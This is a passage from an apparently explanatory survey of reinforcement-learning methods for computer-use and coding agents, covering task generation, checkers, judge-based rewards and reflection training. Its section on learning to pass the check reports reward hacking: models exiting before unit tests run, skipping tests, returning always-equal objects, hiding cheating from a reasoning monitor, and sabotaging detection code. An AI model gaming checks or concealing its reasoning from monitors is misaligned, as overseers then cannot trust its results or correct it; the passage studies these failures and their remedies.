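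Since each attempt ties up a virtual computer for many steps, builders try to avoid groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) runs eight trial attempts at each task with its desktop agent and keeps the task only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running estimate of the agent's success rate on each task and favours tasks near 50%. A task at 10% or 90% gets about 0.28 times the weight of one at 50%, and a fifth of each batch is chosen without the weights so that neglected tasks still come up. The agent's final OSWorld score was 68.7% with this sampling and 63.7% without it.

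### One verdict for fifty steps

If an agent does 49 steps correctly and then fails the task by clicking the wrong button, GRPO lowers the probability of all 50 steps. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each step as a separate training example, but the reward still depends on whether the whole attempt succeeded. Each correctly formatted action in a successful attempt earns 1, and every action in a failed attempt earns 0, even if it was sensible.

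Averaging over the group makes this less crude. Suppose all eight email attempts begin by opening the mail program. The pushes on that action add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or roughly zero, so training barely changes its probability. If both successful attempts and one failed attempt compared the dates of Bob's messages, the total push on comparing dates is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88, so that action becomes more likely. The cancellation works only if the attempts face the same choice in similar situations, and after twenty steps all eight may be on different screens.

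Repeating the whole task also wastes effort on steps the agent has already mastered. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes starting the agent from intermediate states saved from an expert's successful attempts, choosing states where the agent's sampled actions differ from one another. The agent first practises single decisions there, then longer stretches, and finally whole tasks. This reduced interaction with the environment by 56% to 61% compared with plain GRPO, and performance improved. The method requires expert attempts and software whose state can be saved and restored.

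A long attempt also contains more screenshots than a model can process at once. *Qwen-CUA* cuts long attempts into slices of at most 20 screenshots and gives every slice the reward of the whole attempt.

### Manufacturing tasks with checkers

This training takes thousands of tasks, each with a starting state and a success test. *OpenComputer*, the May 2026 system whose generated checkers were described earlier, produces such tasks in bulk. A model first proposes goals that a real user might have. It doesn't see the available checks, since it might otherwise propose only what is easy to check. The system discards goals that are trivial or need files it can't create convincingly. It then matches each remaining goal to the application's checker, and writes a new inspection command if the needed information is accessible but no command reads it yet. Finally, it generates the files and packages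 them with the instruction and the checks.

One of the resulting tasks gives the agent a spreadsheet with 20 sales records. The agent has to add a commission rate with a nested formula (10% for sales above 20,000, 8% from 10,000 to 20,000, and 5% below 10,000), compute each commission, and build a summary sheet. The checks read the workbook directly. They test whether the rate cell contains a formula as well as the right value, so the agent can't pass by typing in the numbers. They also test examples from all three tiers.

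In another case, Wei and colleagues found that their checker for a photo program looked for tags in a database file where the program no longer stored them. The agent had imported, tagged and rated three photos correctly, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed. A perfect attempt would have earned 0.6 with partial credit. If the reward had been all-or-nothing, every attempt would have failed, and the agent would have learned nothing from the task until somebody repaired the checker.

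OpenComputer supplies tasks for training, but Wei and colleagues used them only for evaluation. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind VeriCUA, trained agents on tasks from a similar pipeline. They produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications, whose state a program can set, read and reset. One AI agent builds the starting state and a correctly finished state. Another sees the instruction and the two states, but not the scripts that built them, and writes the checker. If one agent did both jobs, the checker would tend to test whether an agent attempting the task had repeated the construction procedure. The two agents keep working until the checker can tell the two states apart. A vote among language models and trial attempts by a strong model then remove ambiguous or impossible tasks.

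Lv and colleagues also use the agent's attempts to adjust task difficulty. When the agent fails a task, their system finds the earliest wrong step and makes easier tasks from the intermediate goals. It combines tasks the agent already solves into harder ones. Adding these tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%, even though the generated checkers agreed with human experts on only 82.5% of audited attempts.

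### What reinforcement learning has added

The table shows success rates on OSWorld for the first two systems and OSWorld-Verified for CUA-Gym. All three used checkers for the reward.

| System | Starting model | Source of tasks | Before any training | After all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComputerRL (Lai and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | Collected by hand, then expanded | 15.2 | 45.8 |
| ScaleCUA (Lv and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | Generated | 41.8 | 68.7 |
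| CUA-Gym (Wang and colleagues), smaller model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Generated | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym (Wang and colleagues), larger model | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Generated | 62.2 | 72.6 |

These gains aren't all due to reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues give the clearest breakdown. Imitating successful attempts by several stronger models raised their agent from 15.2% to 31.9%, and a first round of reinforcement learning raised it to 42.0%. The agent's attempts had then become too alike for comparisons within a group to be informative, so the researchers fine-tuned it on successful attempts saved from different points in training. This left the score about the same (41.5%) but made the attempts more varied, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.8%. In total, imitating the stronger models added 16.7 points, and the later training added 13.9.

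ComputerRL's agents can also call functions inside applications, which makes them hard to compare with other systems. Access to those functions alone raised an untrained GPT-4o agent's score from 11.2% to 26.2%.

CUA-Gym first trained its models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller model then scored about 53%, slightly below where it started, so reinforcement learning seems to account for its whole gain. Training on 12,000 tasks improved the agent more than training on 3,000 or 1,400. The agent also learned to issue several actions at once when their results were predictable, such as opening a menu and choosing an export format. This shortened its attempts by 33% to 45% at the same success rate. Training did not reward speed directly, but attempts that ran out of steps failed, so quicker attempts did better within their groups.

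It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning helped the highest-scoring agents. Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the general-purpose Qwen3.7. Its developers used about 40,000 tasks and nearly 100,000 virtual processors, and they refreshed both the demonstrations and the tasks between training runs. In the only reinforcement-learning run they report separately, the score on held-out tasks rose from 73.4% to 77.0%, but they chose the version of the model that did best on those same tasks. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a similar cycle, in which good attempts by the latest agent become demonstrations for the next. UI-TARS-2 reached 47.5% on OSWorld, but that score combines the effects of all the training stages.

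#### Unfamiliar software

Lv and colleagues trained their agent on generated tasks covering all ten of OSWorld's application areas. Its score of 68.7% on the benchmark therefore measures how well it does new tasks in familiar software.

CUA-Gym has a better test of transfer because its training did not include WebArena's sites. On WebArena, the smaller model improved from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one from 54.0% to 56.0%. These gains are much smaller than those on OSWorld-Verified, especially for the larger model. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once, so the larger model's two-point gain is weak evidence of transfer.

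More varied practice might help. Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to imitate 3,000 successful attempts, drawn from either 10 or 80 web applications. Using 80 applications helped modestly, and doubling the number of attempts from those 80 helped much more. They conclude that more attempts can't substitute for more variety, but to support this they would also need to test 6,000 attempts from the 10 applications, which they didn't do.

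Wei and colleagues' results suggest that small agents in particular do worse when moved to a different benchmark. EvoCUA-8B, an agent trained on synthetic experience, scores 46.1% on OSWorld-Verified but fully completes only 10.9% of OpenComputer's tasks. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 75.0% and 68.3%. Small models may be bad at OpenComputer's harder tasks whether or not their training is specialised, since the general-purpose Qwen-3.5-9B also falls, from 41.8% to 7.8%.

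### Training on a judge's verdicts

With a judge, developers don't have to write a checker for each task, and they can train agents on websites whose internal state they can't access. WebRL, an early system for web agents, used a judge trained for the purpose. Yang, Wu and colleagues train on live websites with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A typical run makes 43,200 judge calls and costs about $545, so they also trained a small judge to replace GPT-4.1. Their agent has 4 billion parameters, started from 412 demonstrations and reaches 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web. But a judge also scores that benchmark, and Rosset and colleagues found that the standard judge passes many failed attempts. An agent trained to satisfy one judge may score higher than it should if the benchmark's judge makes the same mistakes.

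Better judges seem to train better agents. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), a phone agent's score rose from 19.7% to 23.9% when its reward came from a judge that writes criteria for each task. Three other judges in the same training setup produced smaller gains. Training with the small judge from *VeriCUA*, which was trained to inspect the computer, raised the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts by 3.2 points, and by 5.4 points on held-out tasks involving several applications.

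#### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sumyk and Kosovan try to correct the reward instead of improving the judge. Let *r* be the true outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let *v* be the judge's verdict. A failed attempt receives an average verdict equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). A successful one receives an average of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR). Both cases fit one equation:

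average verdict = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r

Solving for *r* and putting the actual verdict in place of the average gives:

corrected reward = (v − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the denominator is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A pass gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and a fail gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A truly successful attempt passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A failed attempt passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. The correction recovers the true reward on average, but makes individual rewards more extreme. If the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the denominator is close to zero and the rewards are mostly noise.

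Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their tasks to estimate error rates for each operating system. They trained the agent UI-TARS with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which another model estimates the expected reward. The table shows benchmark success rates for each system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
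| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw verdicts, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts of a small judge that sees only the last screenshot helped on every benchmark. The table shows gains of 10 to 13.5 points, although according to the paper's conclusion, raw rewards slightly hurt performance on OSWorld. On OSWorld, the correction added a further 1.4 points, or about five tasks.

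The correction itself probably doesn't explain the larger differences. It would have no effect in GRPO, where all attempts in a group are at the same task. If the error rates are constant within the group, the correction subtracts the same number from every verdict and divides by the same number. GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation. In a group with two passes and six fails, the corrected rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. Estimating the rates separately for each application wouldn't change this, since every group would still have one pair of rates.

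A similar argument applies to PPO, although it doesn't compare attempts in this way. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average, and multiplying every reward by a constant is much like taking larger training steps. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge this invariance. When they train one agent per operating system, a single pair of error rates covers the whole run, so the correction should do little more than change the step size. Yet it appeared to help most in this setting, by 5.1 points on average, which could be due to larger steps or luck. When they train one agent for all three systems, the correction does change how much each system's verdicts count, and it added 1.4 to 2.0 points.

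### When a wrong verdict teaches the wrong thing

In a retry loop, a false negative does more harm than a false positive because the agent throws away finished work. In training, false positives are usually worse. If the judge misses the only success in a group of eight attempts, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. If all eight attempts fail and the judge passes one, that failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest the method can give in a group of this size.

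When success is rare, most of the attempts that training reinforces may be failures. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time and the judge has the error rates from the worked example, only 30% of the attempts the judge passes are correct. With the Universal Verifier's rates (1% false positives and 32% false negatives), 78% are correct. That verifier's strictness is an advantage in training, although it is harmful in retries.

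Purely random false positives would do limited harm, because they fall on good and bad methods alike and average out over many attempts. Consistent errors are more dangerous because they can favour a worse method. Suppose the agent can do the email errand either by comparing dates first or by forwarding the first message on the list. Comparing dates succeeds half the time, and its failures usually end with the agent running out of steps, so the judge passes only 5% of those failures. Forwarding the first message succeeds 20% of the time, but its failures end on a page that says "Message sent", and the judge passes 60% of them. If the judge recognises 80% of true successes, it passes 42.5% of the attempts that compare dates and 64% of those that forward the first message. Training will therefore favour forwarding the first message, and more training will make the agent worse at the real task.

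Consistent false negatives can also mislead the agent by discouraging a good method whose results the judge can't detect, but they don't train it to get better at a wrong one. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with ZeroGUI, a 2025 system, in which false-positive rewards destabilised training. This is partly why they chose checkers for CUA-Gym.

### Learning to pass the check

When a checker supplies the reward, reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever passed, but the reward doesn't indicate why it passed. A shortcut that the agent finds once by chance can quickly become common, because it often passes every time while real attempts at the task pass only sometimes. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking.

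In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a reasoning model that learned to cheat while OpenAI was training it on coding tasks. One trick was to make the program exit before all the unit tests had run, which the environment counted as a pass. Another was to make the test software skip the tests. Both tricks became widespread during training, and OpenAI had to fix the environments. The researchers then used another model as a monitor to look for cheating, which worked much better when the monitor could read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. However, when they penalised the agent for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it eventually learned to get past the monitor by cheating without mentioning it.

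In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat and trained it in real coding environments they knew to be exploitable. One trick was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeds. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour got worse in situations unrelated to the tests. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Because the researchers supplied the tricks, the study doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

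#### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to fix the check, but this works only for tricks that somebody has noticed, and a stronger agent may find others. CUA-Gym tries to prevent them by separating the agent that writes the checker from the one that sets up the task, scanning for forbidden patterns, and having models vote on how exploitable each task is. During training, the reward and the benchmark score rose together, which is a good sign because reward hacking would tend to raise only the reward. But Wang and colleagues didn't train on tasks made without these precautions, so it isn't clear how much the precautions helped. They also say that loose checks may remain. Because their checkers read only the final state, an agent that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same reward as one that edits it cleanly.

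As one remedy, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer associated passing the tests with breaking rules. This protects against the worst side effects but doesn't produce an agent that does the task, so it can't replace a reliable check of the agent's work.

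Builders can check whether an agent is learning the intended task by adding a second measurement that isn't used in the reward, such as human labels on a random sample of attempts. If the reward keeps rising but the share of attempts that people approve does not, the agent is probably learning to pass the check without getting better at the task.

### Does training need a verifier?

Despite these hazards, *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument against stopping at imitation of good demonstrations. It compares two ways of improving the same base model with the same amount of data. One learner imitates correct solutions, while the other writes its own solutions and finds out which are correct. Setlur and colleagues prove that the second learner can do better, and that its lead widens as the permitted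 length of a solution and the amount of training data grow.

The proof requires two conditions on the base model. First, its correct solutions to a problem must vary a lot, for example in length and style. An imitator has to reproduce this variety, including differences unrelated to correctness, and longer solutions have more room for such differences. A learner that uses verdicts needs only to favour those of its own solutions that score well. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its average one. Otherwise there are no better solutions for the verdicts to identify, as when every attempt in a group fails. The proof also requires the verdicts to be informative about correctness, so the result does not cover a badly biased judge.

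Setlur and colleagues experimented on mathematics and simplified problems, and compute in their theory mainly means longer answers. On a desktop, running the virtual machines uses much of the resources, so a method that needs fewer attempts can work better in practice. *ENVS* (2026) describes a system that searches through possible actions in OSWorld, keeps the attempts that pass the benchmark's tests, and trains the agent to imitate them. It did better than one style of reinforcement learning and used less compute. *WebGym* (2026) reports an increase from 26.2% to 42.9% on its own test tasks for a web agent that trained only on its successful attempts. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because both methods use verdicts to choose what to imitate. But they suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a verdict, and that also learning from failures may add less.

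The second condition also helps explain why most of these systems start with imitation. On OSWorld's multi-application workflows, Lai and colleagues' agent succeeded 3.3% of the time before training and 10.8% after imitation. If all of those tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail 76% of the time at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one.

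## Training agents to reflect

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the success signal from an attempt and ignores any explanation the agent could give of what went wrong. Reflexion uses the explanation but doesn't update the model's weights. Several methods now combine the two approaches by training on the reflections. Some need a success signal for two attempts at every task, while others need far less feedback. They also differ in whether the agent still performs better when it later acts without reflecting. This matters because reflecting takes time and retrying requires a success signal.

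### Rewarding a correction that works

SCoRe, from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), is an early example. The model answers a question and then revises its answer without being told whether it was right. Training scores both answers against the correct one. If only correctness were rewarded, the model could learn to give its best answer first and change nothing. SCoRe uses two stages to prevent this. In the first, the model is rewarded for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the model before SCoRe training. In the second, both answers are rewarded, with a bonus for fixing a mistake and a penalty for making a right answer wrong.

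Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of competition maths problems right on its first attempt and 41.4% after revising. After training, it got 60.0% right on its first attempt and 64.4% after revising. Training turned an 11-point loss from revising into a gain of about four points, and it also raised first-attempt accuracy by more than seven points.

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, reward only the words of the reflection:

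1. The model attempts a task, and a checker tests the result.
2. After a failure, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with the explanation in its input.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO makes the words of the explanation more probable. The words of both attempts get an advantage of zero.

The training aims to teach the model to reflect in general, rather than to give particular answers. Bensal and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In function calling, the model picks one of up to eight software functions and fills in its parameters, and the call must match the dataset's answer exactly. In Countdown, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and a program can check the solution without an answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

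| Task and model | First try, before training | Second try, before training | First try, after training | Second try, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, Qwen2-7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

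Training improved every model's first tries, although it never rewarded them. First tries gained an average of 7.8 points on function calling and 12.3 on Countdown, compared with 9.0 and 16.0 for second tries, so most of the benefit remains when the model does not reflect.

The reflections also became more useful. Qwen2-7B repaired about 9% of its failed function calls before training and 18% afterwards. As in the oracle-label experiments, the second-try scores are calculated assuming a checker identifies the failures, so a retry can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

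Bensal and colleagues suggest that rewarding reflections improves first answers because it improves the model's reasoning more generally. The improvement could also have a simpler cause: a reflection can contain the right answer or a worked solution, and then rewarding its words is close to rewarding the answer. For Qwen2-1.5B, training reduced the share of calls with the wrong function from 33.9% to 21.3%, while the share with wrong parameters stayed at 25.3%. That looks more like learning part of the task than becoming better at reasoning in general. The main experiments don't include a model trained by rewarding correct answers directly, so they can't show that rewarding reflections works better.

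### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

An agent that can tell when it has failed is useful even if it can't fix the mistake, because it can ask for help. Zhu (2026) argues in *Closing the Reflection Gap* that ordinary reinforcement learning works against this ability. In the experiments, an agent writes a database query, sees the result or an error message, and then marks its own answer as right or wrong.

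When a result looks odd, the agent may mark its answer as wrong. If the answer is wrong, the attempt earns no reward, and GRPO makes everything in it less probable, including the correct mark. If the answer is right, GRPO makes the mistaken mark more probable. Because agents tend to express doubt in attempts that fail, training that makes those attempts less probable also tends to make agents express doubt less often.

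Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus when the mark matches the outcome:

reward = success + α × match

Both terms are 0 or 1. In the main experiments, α is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and 0 after that. The bonus needs no extra labels because training already uses the outcome. The table shows the advantages in a group with one attempt of each kind.

| Answer | Agent's mark | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
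|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1.00 | +1.09 |
| Right | Wrong | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.00 | −1.09 |

In this group, training discourages the honest failure only slightly less than the dishonest one. The bonus matters far more when all the attempts at a task fail, where ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. If the agent admits failure in two of eight failed attempts, those two get a reward of 0.1 and the others get zero. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the bonus cancels out, and the two honest attempts get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they had been the only two successes.

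The next table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters that could revise its query over up to six turns. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Correct answers | Wrong answers among those marked right | Right answers among those marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 25.0% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 75.1% | 22.8% | 44.4% |
| RefGRPO | 76.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |

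The fall from 44.4% to 7.7% happened mainly because the agent seldom marked its answers as wrong, and doesn't mean that it became good at noticing its errors. The paper's averages imply that after RefGRPO the agent marked only about 1.6% of its answers as wrong, when 23.5% were wrong. It caught roughly one error in sixteen, compared with one in six after ordinary training. The share of wrong answers among those it marked right barely changed.

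A smaller model that wrote only one query per question did better. With the bonus kept at 0.1 throughout, it caught 30.2% of its errors, compared with 26.3% after ordinary training, and it raised almost no false alarms.

The bonus probably limits how much doubt an agent expresses. With a yes-or-no mark, the agent maximises its expected bonus by marking whichever outcome is more likely. An agent that is 60% sure of an answer should therefore always mark it as right, which hides its 40% doubt. Zhu proposes graded confidence scores as a next step.

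#### Self-assessment as the only reward

Zhu also took partly trained versions of the smaller model and continued their training without outcome labels, using the agent's own mark as the reward. The training left out the words of the mark, so the agent couldn't learn directly to approve everything. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% when starting from RefGRPO, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% when starting from ordinary training. The ordinarily trained agent was soon approving nearly every attempt, compared with about 83% for the RefGRPO agent. This made the ordinarily trained agent's rewards equal within each group, which stopped its learning.

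In this test, self-assessment replaces a success signal. But the agent had already learned to assess itself from true outcomes on the same kind of task, and it gets some evidence from a query's result. The test doesn't show that an agent could rely on self-assessment from the start, or that its self-assessments would stay useful on unfamiliar tasks.

### Training on explanations alone

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, remove the reward altogether. In their method, retrospection-only fine-tuning (ROFT), an agent attempts to repair some software and then writes four short explanations of the attempt. Each should name a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. Training then makes the words of these explanations more probable,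 given the record of the attempt:

loss = −(average log-probability of each word in the explanations)

The agent's actions are part of the input, but training doesn't directly make them more or less likely. Explanations of failures count as much as explanations of successes. The agent's prompt contains no explanations on later tasks, so any benefit must come from the changed weights.

In one failed attempt, the agent fixed a name clash in one function but missed the same clash in another. In its explanation, the agent recommended checking related functions whenever an internal name could clash with a user's.

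Light and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small 2026 model, with ROFT and with GRPO on the same 767 tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 23.9% |
| GRPO, 40 updates | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| ROFT, 20 updates | 49.2% | 29.0% |

ROFT was also faster than GRPO. It reached 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified after ten updates and 1.29 hours, whereas GRPO's 40 updates took 8.30 hours. After 40 updates each, ROFT had used about half as much time and half as many attempts.

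The paper's abstract gives ROFT's SWE-bench Pro score as 26.8%, but an appendix reports 212 of 731 tasks solved, which is 29.0%. The abstract is probably out of date. ROFT leads GRPO by 3.7 points if its score is 29.0%, but by only 1.5 points if it is 26.8%.

ROFT's lead on SWE-bench Verified is only six tasks out of 500. The paper doesn't report repeats of the main training runs, and a change of settings could move the score by more than six tasks. For example, ROFT solved 14 fewer tasks with eight explanations per attempt than with four. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) measured how much results vary when researchers repeat the training of a computer-use agent. They estimate that if other experiments vary as much as theirs, a single-run gain of the size usually published would point in the wrong direction about a third of the time. That may not hold for coding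 agents, but it is a good reason to treat ROFT's lead as weak evidence of an improvement.

The result was similar for a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. After 20 updates with each method, the model solved 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified with ROFT and 55.8% with GRPO. ROFT took 1.93 hours, while GRPO took 5.33 hours. The safest conclusion is that ROFT roughly matched GRPO in much less time.

It is less certain how much of ROFT's gain comes from explaining. Light and colleagues also trained the model to imitate its own attempts, without explanations and without selecting the good ones. This model reached 47.0%, and its gain over the untrained model was more than half as large as ROFT's. Some of the benefit may therefore come from further training on almost any of the model's own text about these tasks.

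#### What "without a verifier" means

Light and colleagues write that ROFT works "without using a verifier". This is true of the training loss, which contains no reward, but not of the whole experiment.

In the standard setup, the record that the model explains includes the final verdict and up to 3,000 characters of test output, so the model knows whether it passed and often which tests failed. Light and colleagues also selected the training tasks by outcome, keeping only those on which the untrained model had succeeded at least once and failed at least once in three attempts. They did this because GRPO needs mixed results, but it also gave ROFT tasks of suitable difficulty.

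In a separate run, the researchers removed the verdict and the final test output from the record. The agent solved 246 of the 500 tasks, the same number as in the standard run. This is the best evidence for their claim, but the agent could still see the results of any tests it had run itself, which provide a lot of evidence about whether a program works. The run also used the same selected tasks.

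Outcomes were also useful for deciding when to stop training, since a builder with no success signal wouldn't see performance decline. Light and colleagues recorded ROFT's average training reward but didn't train on it. The reward peaked near update 18, then fell from 0.563 to 0.483 by update 40. They think the explanations became repetitive as the same tasks recurred.

The no-verdict run therefore supports the narrower claim that, on a suitable set of coding tasks, the agent can write its explanations without the final verdict because it can test its own work. The email agent has no comparable test. If it forwards the wrong message and sees a confirmation, it may write a confident explanation of why it succeeded, and training would make that explanation more likely.

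#### Tasks that began at zero

Unlike GRPO, ROFT can train on tasks that the agent always fails. To test this, Light and colleagues trained separate copies of the model, each on a single task that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, one copy solved a SymPy task in 1.75% of attempts and another solved a SymbiFlow task in 3.29%. On a Django task, the success rate peaked at 1.15% and ended at 0.73%.

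These results are weaker than they sound. The untrained model failed all 64 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/64, or 4.7%, which is higher than any of the final rates. A thousand more attempts by the untrained model would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't report them. If the true rate was 1%, training with GRPO would occasionally produce a success too. The record of each attempt also normally includes output from the task's own tests, so the model may have learned from their error messages.

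A fourth task gives better evidence of learning. The untrained model solved it in 2 of 64 attempts (about 3%), and ROFT raised the rate to 12% after 40 updates and about 16% after 100.

#### How explaining could change acting

The same weights produce the explanations and the actions, so training on one can affect the other. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the steps in 254 recorded attempts as correct or incorrect, then measured which steps had become more probable after ten updates. With ROFT, 32.4% of correct steps became more probable, compared with 21.2% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%. This fits GRPO's known weakness of rewarding or punishing all the steps of an attempt together, whereas training on an explanation that identifies the bad decision can be more selective.

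The subject of the reflection also seems to matter. In another run, the model was prompted to give a more direct solution after each success. The agent's later attempts had 13.1% fewer turns, though it received no reward for keeping them short. Its success rate over the same stretch of training was 58.4%, compared with 61.6% with the usual prompt. That difference could be due to chance, or the agent could have begun to skip useful checks.

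### Noticing mistakes on a screen

Like the critics described earlier, agents that imitate recordings have few mistakes to learn from. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) also creates examples of mistakes from existing recordings, but uses them to train the agent itself. The model practises checking whether an action had the intended effect, undoing it if not, and choosing a different action next. It then practises in live phone apps, where its own mistakes provide more training examples.

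*History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents* (2025) addresses a related weakness. Many agents reason about each screen without considering earlier steps, which makes it hard to notice that the last click did nothing. This method shows the agent its past errors with guidance on correcting them, then uses reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning that considers earlier steps. Both methods change how the agent reasons during an attempt, so reflection is part of normal use rather than a separate step that a builder can drop.

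Sahu and Pandey show that such training can have uneven results. They studied a 35-billion-parameter agent on imitation websites, where it often acted on incorrect assumptions about what was on the screen. On a copy of LinkedIn, it clicked Send on an empty note because it treated the note as already typed. On a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, it placed the right order but kept going, sometimes ordering something else.

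A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked at each screen and stated whether the task was complete and what to do next. Putting this advice in the agent's prompt fixed the Fiverr problem. It didn't help on a copy of the job site Indeed, where the agent kept stating that a filter was already active. The researchers then trained the agent on the corrected actions. The table shows how often the agent took the right action in new situations of the same kind, as an average and standard deviation over five training runs.

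| Correction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when the task is done | 0% | 97% ± 6 |
| Clicking a field it had missed | 0% | 71% ± 26 |
| Clicking a filter it believed was active | 5% | 53% ± 35 |
| Finding an empty field and writing suitable text | 0% | 14% ± 4 |

Stopping is always the same action, so it is probably easier to learn than clicking in a particular place. The agent couldn't learn it from reward alone, because it never tried stopping at the right moment and so was never rewarded for it. It first had to imitate the other model's correction.

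The judge chose the situations, supplied the corrections and defined the right action, so the percentages mainly measure whether the agent learned to agree with the judge. A check of the websites' databases gives independent evidence for one task, on the LinkedIn copy. The trained agent completed it in 8 of 20 attempts and the original agent in none of 15. The correction led to a completed task only when no other problem prevented it.

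### Judging progress in hindsight

On a long task, an agent could also estimate its progress. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first simply asked agents for such estimates in WebShop. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% with a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% with GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent treated a colour as already selected when it was only available, and estimated its progress at 80%.

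The models then received example attempts with progress estimates that the same model had added after seeing how each attempt ended. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random estimates gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so the estimates account for about two points of the gain and the examples for the rest.

Their training method, RePro, applies this to the agent's own attempts. The agent estimates its progress at each step, and after the attempt it goes back and revises the estimates in light of the outcome. The difference between successive revised estimates becomes a reward for the step between them:

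step reward = β × (next progress estimate − current progress estimate)

The constant β sets the size of the reward. When the rewards are added up over an attempt, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving β times the difference between the last and first estimates. The rewards therefore change which steps get credit but have little effect on which attempts score well. Further rewards encourage the agent's live estimates to match the revised ones.

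The table shows each method's best success rate on WebShop. All three used a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. Before that, the second and third methods imitated examples whose progress estimates came from an outside model.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress estimates in the prompt only | 73.4% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| Imitation first, no progress rewards | 75.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
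| RePro | 81.6% | 83.6% | 84.4% |

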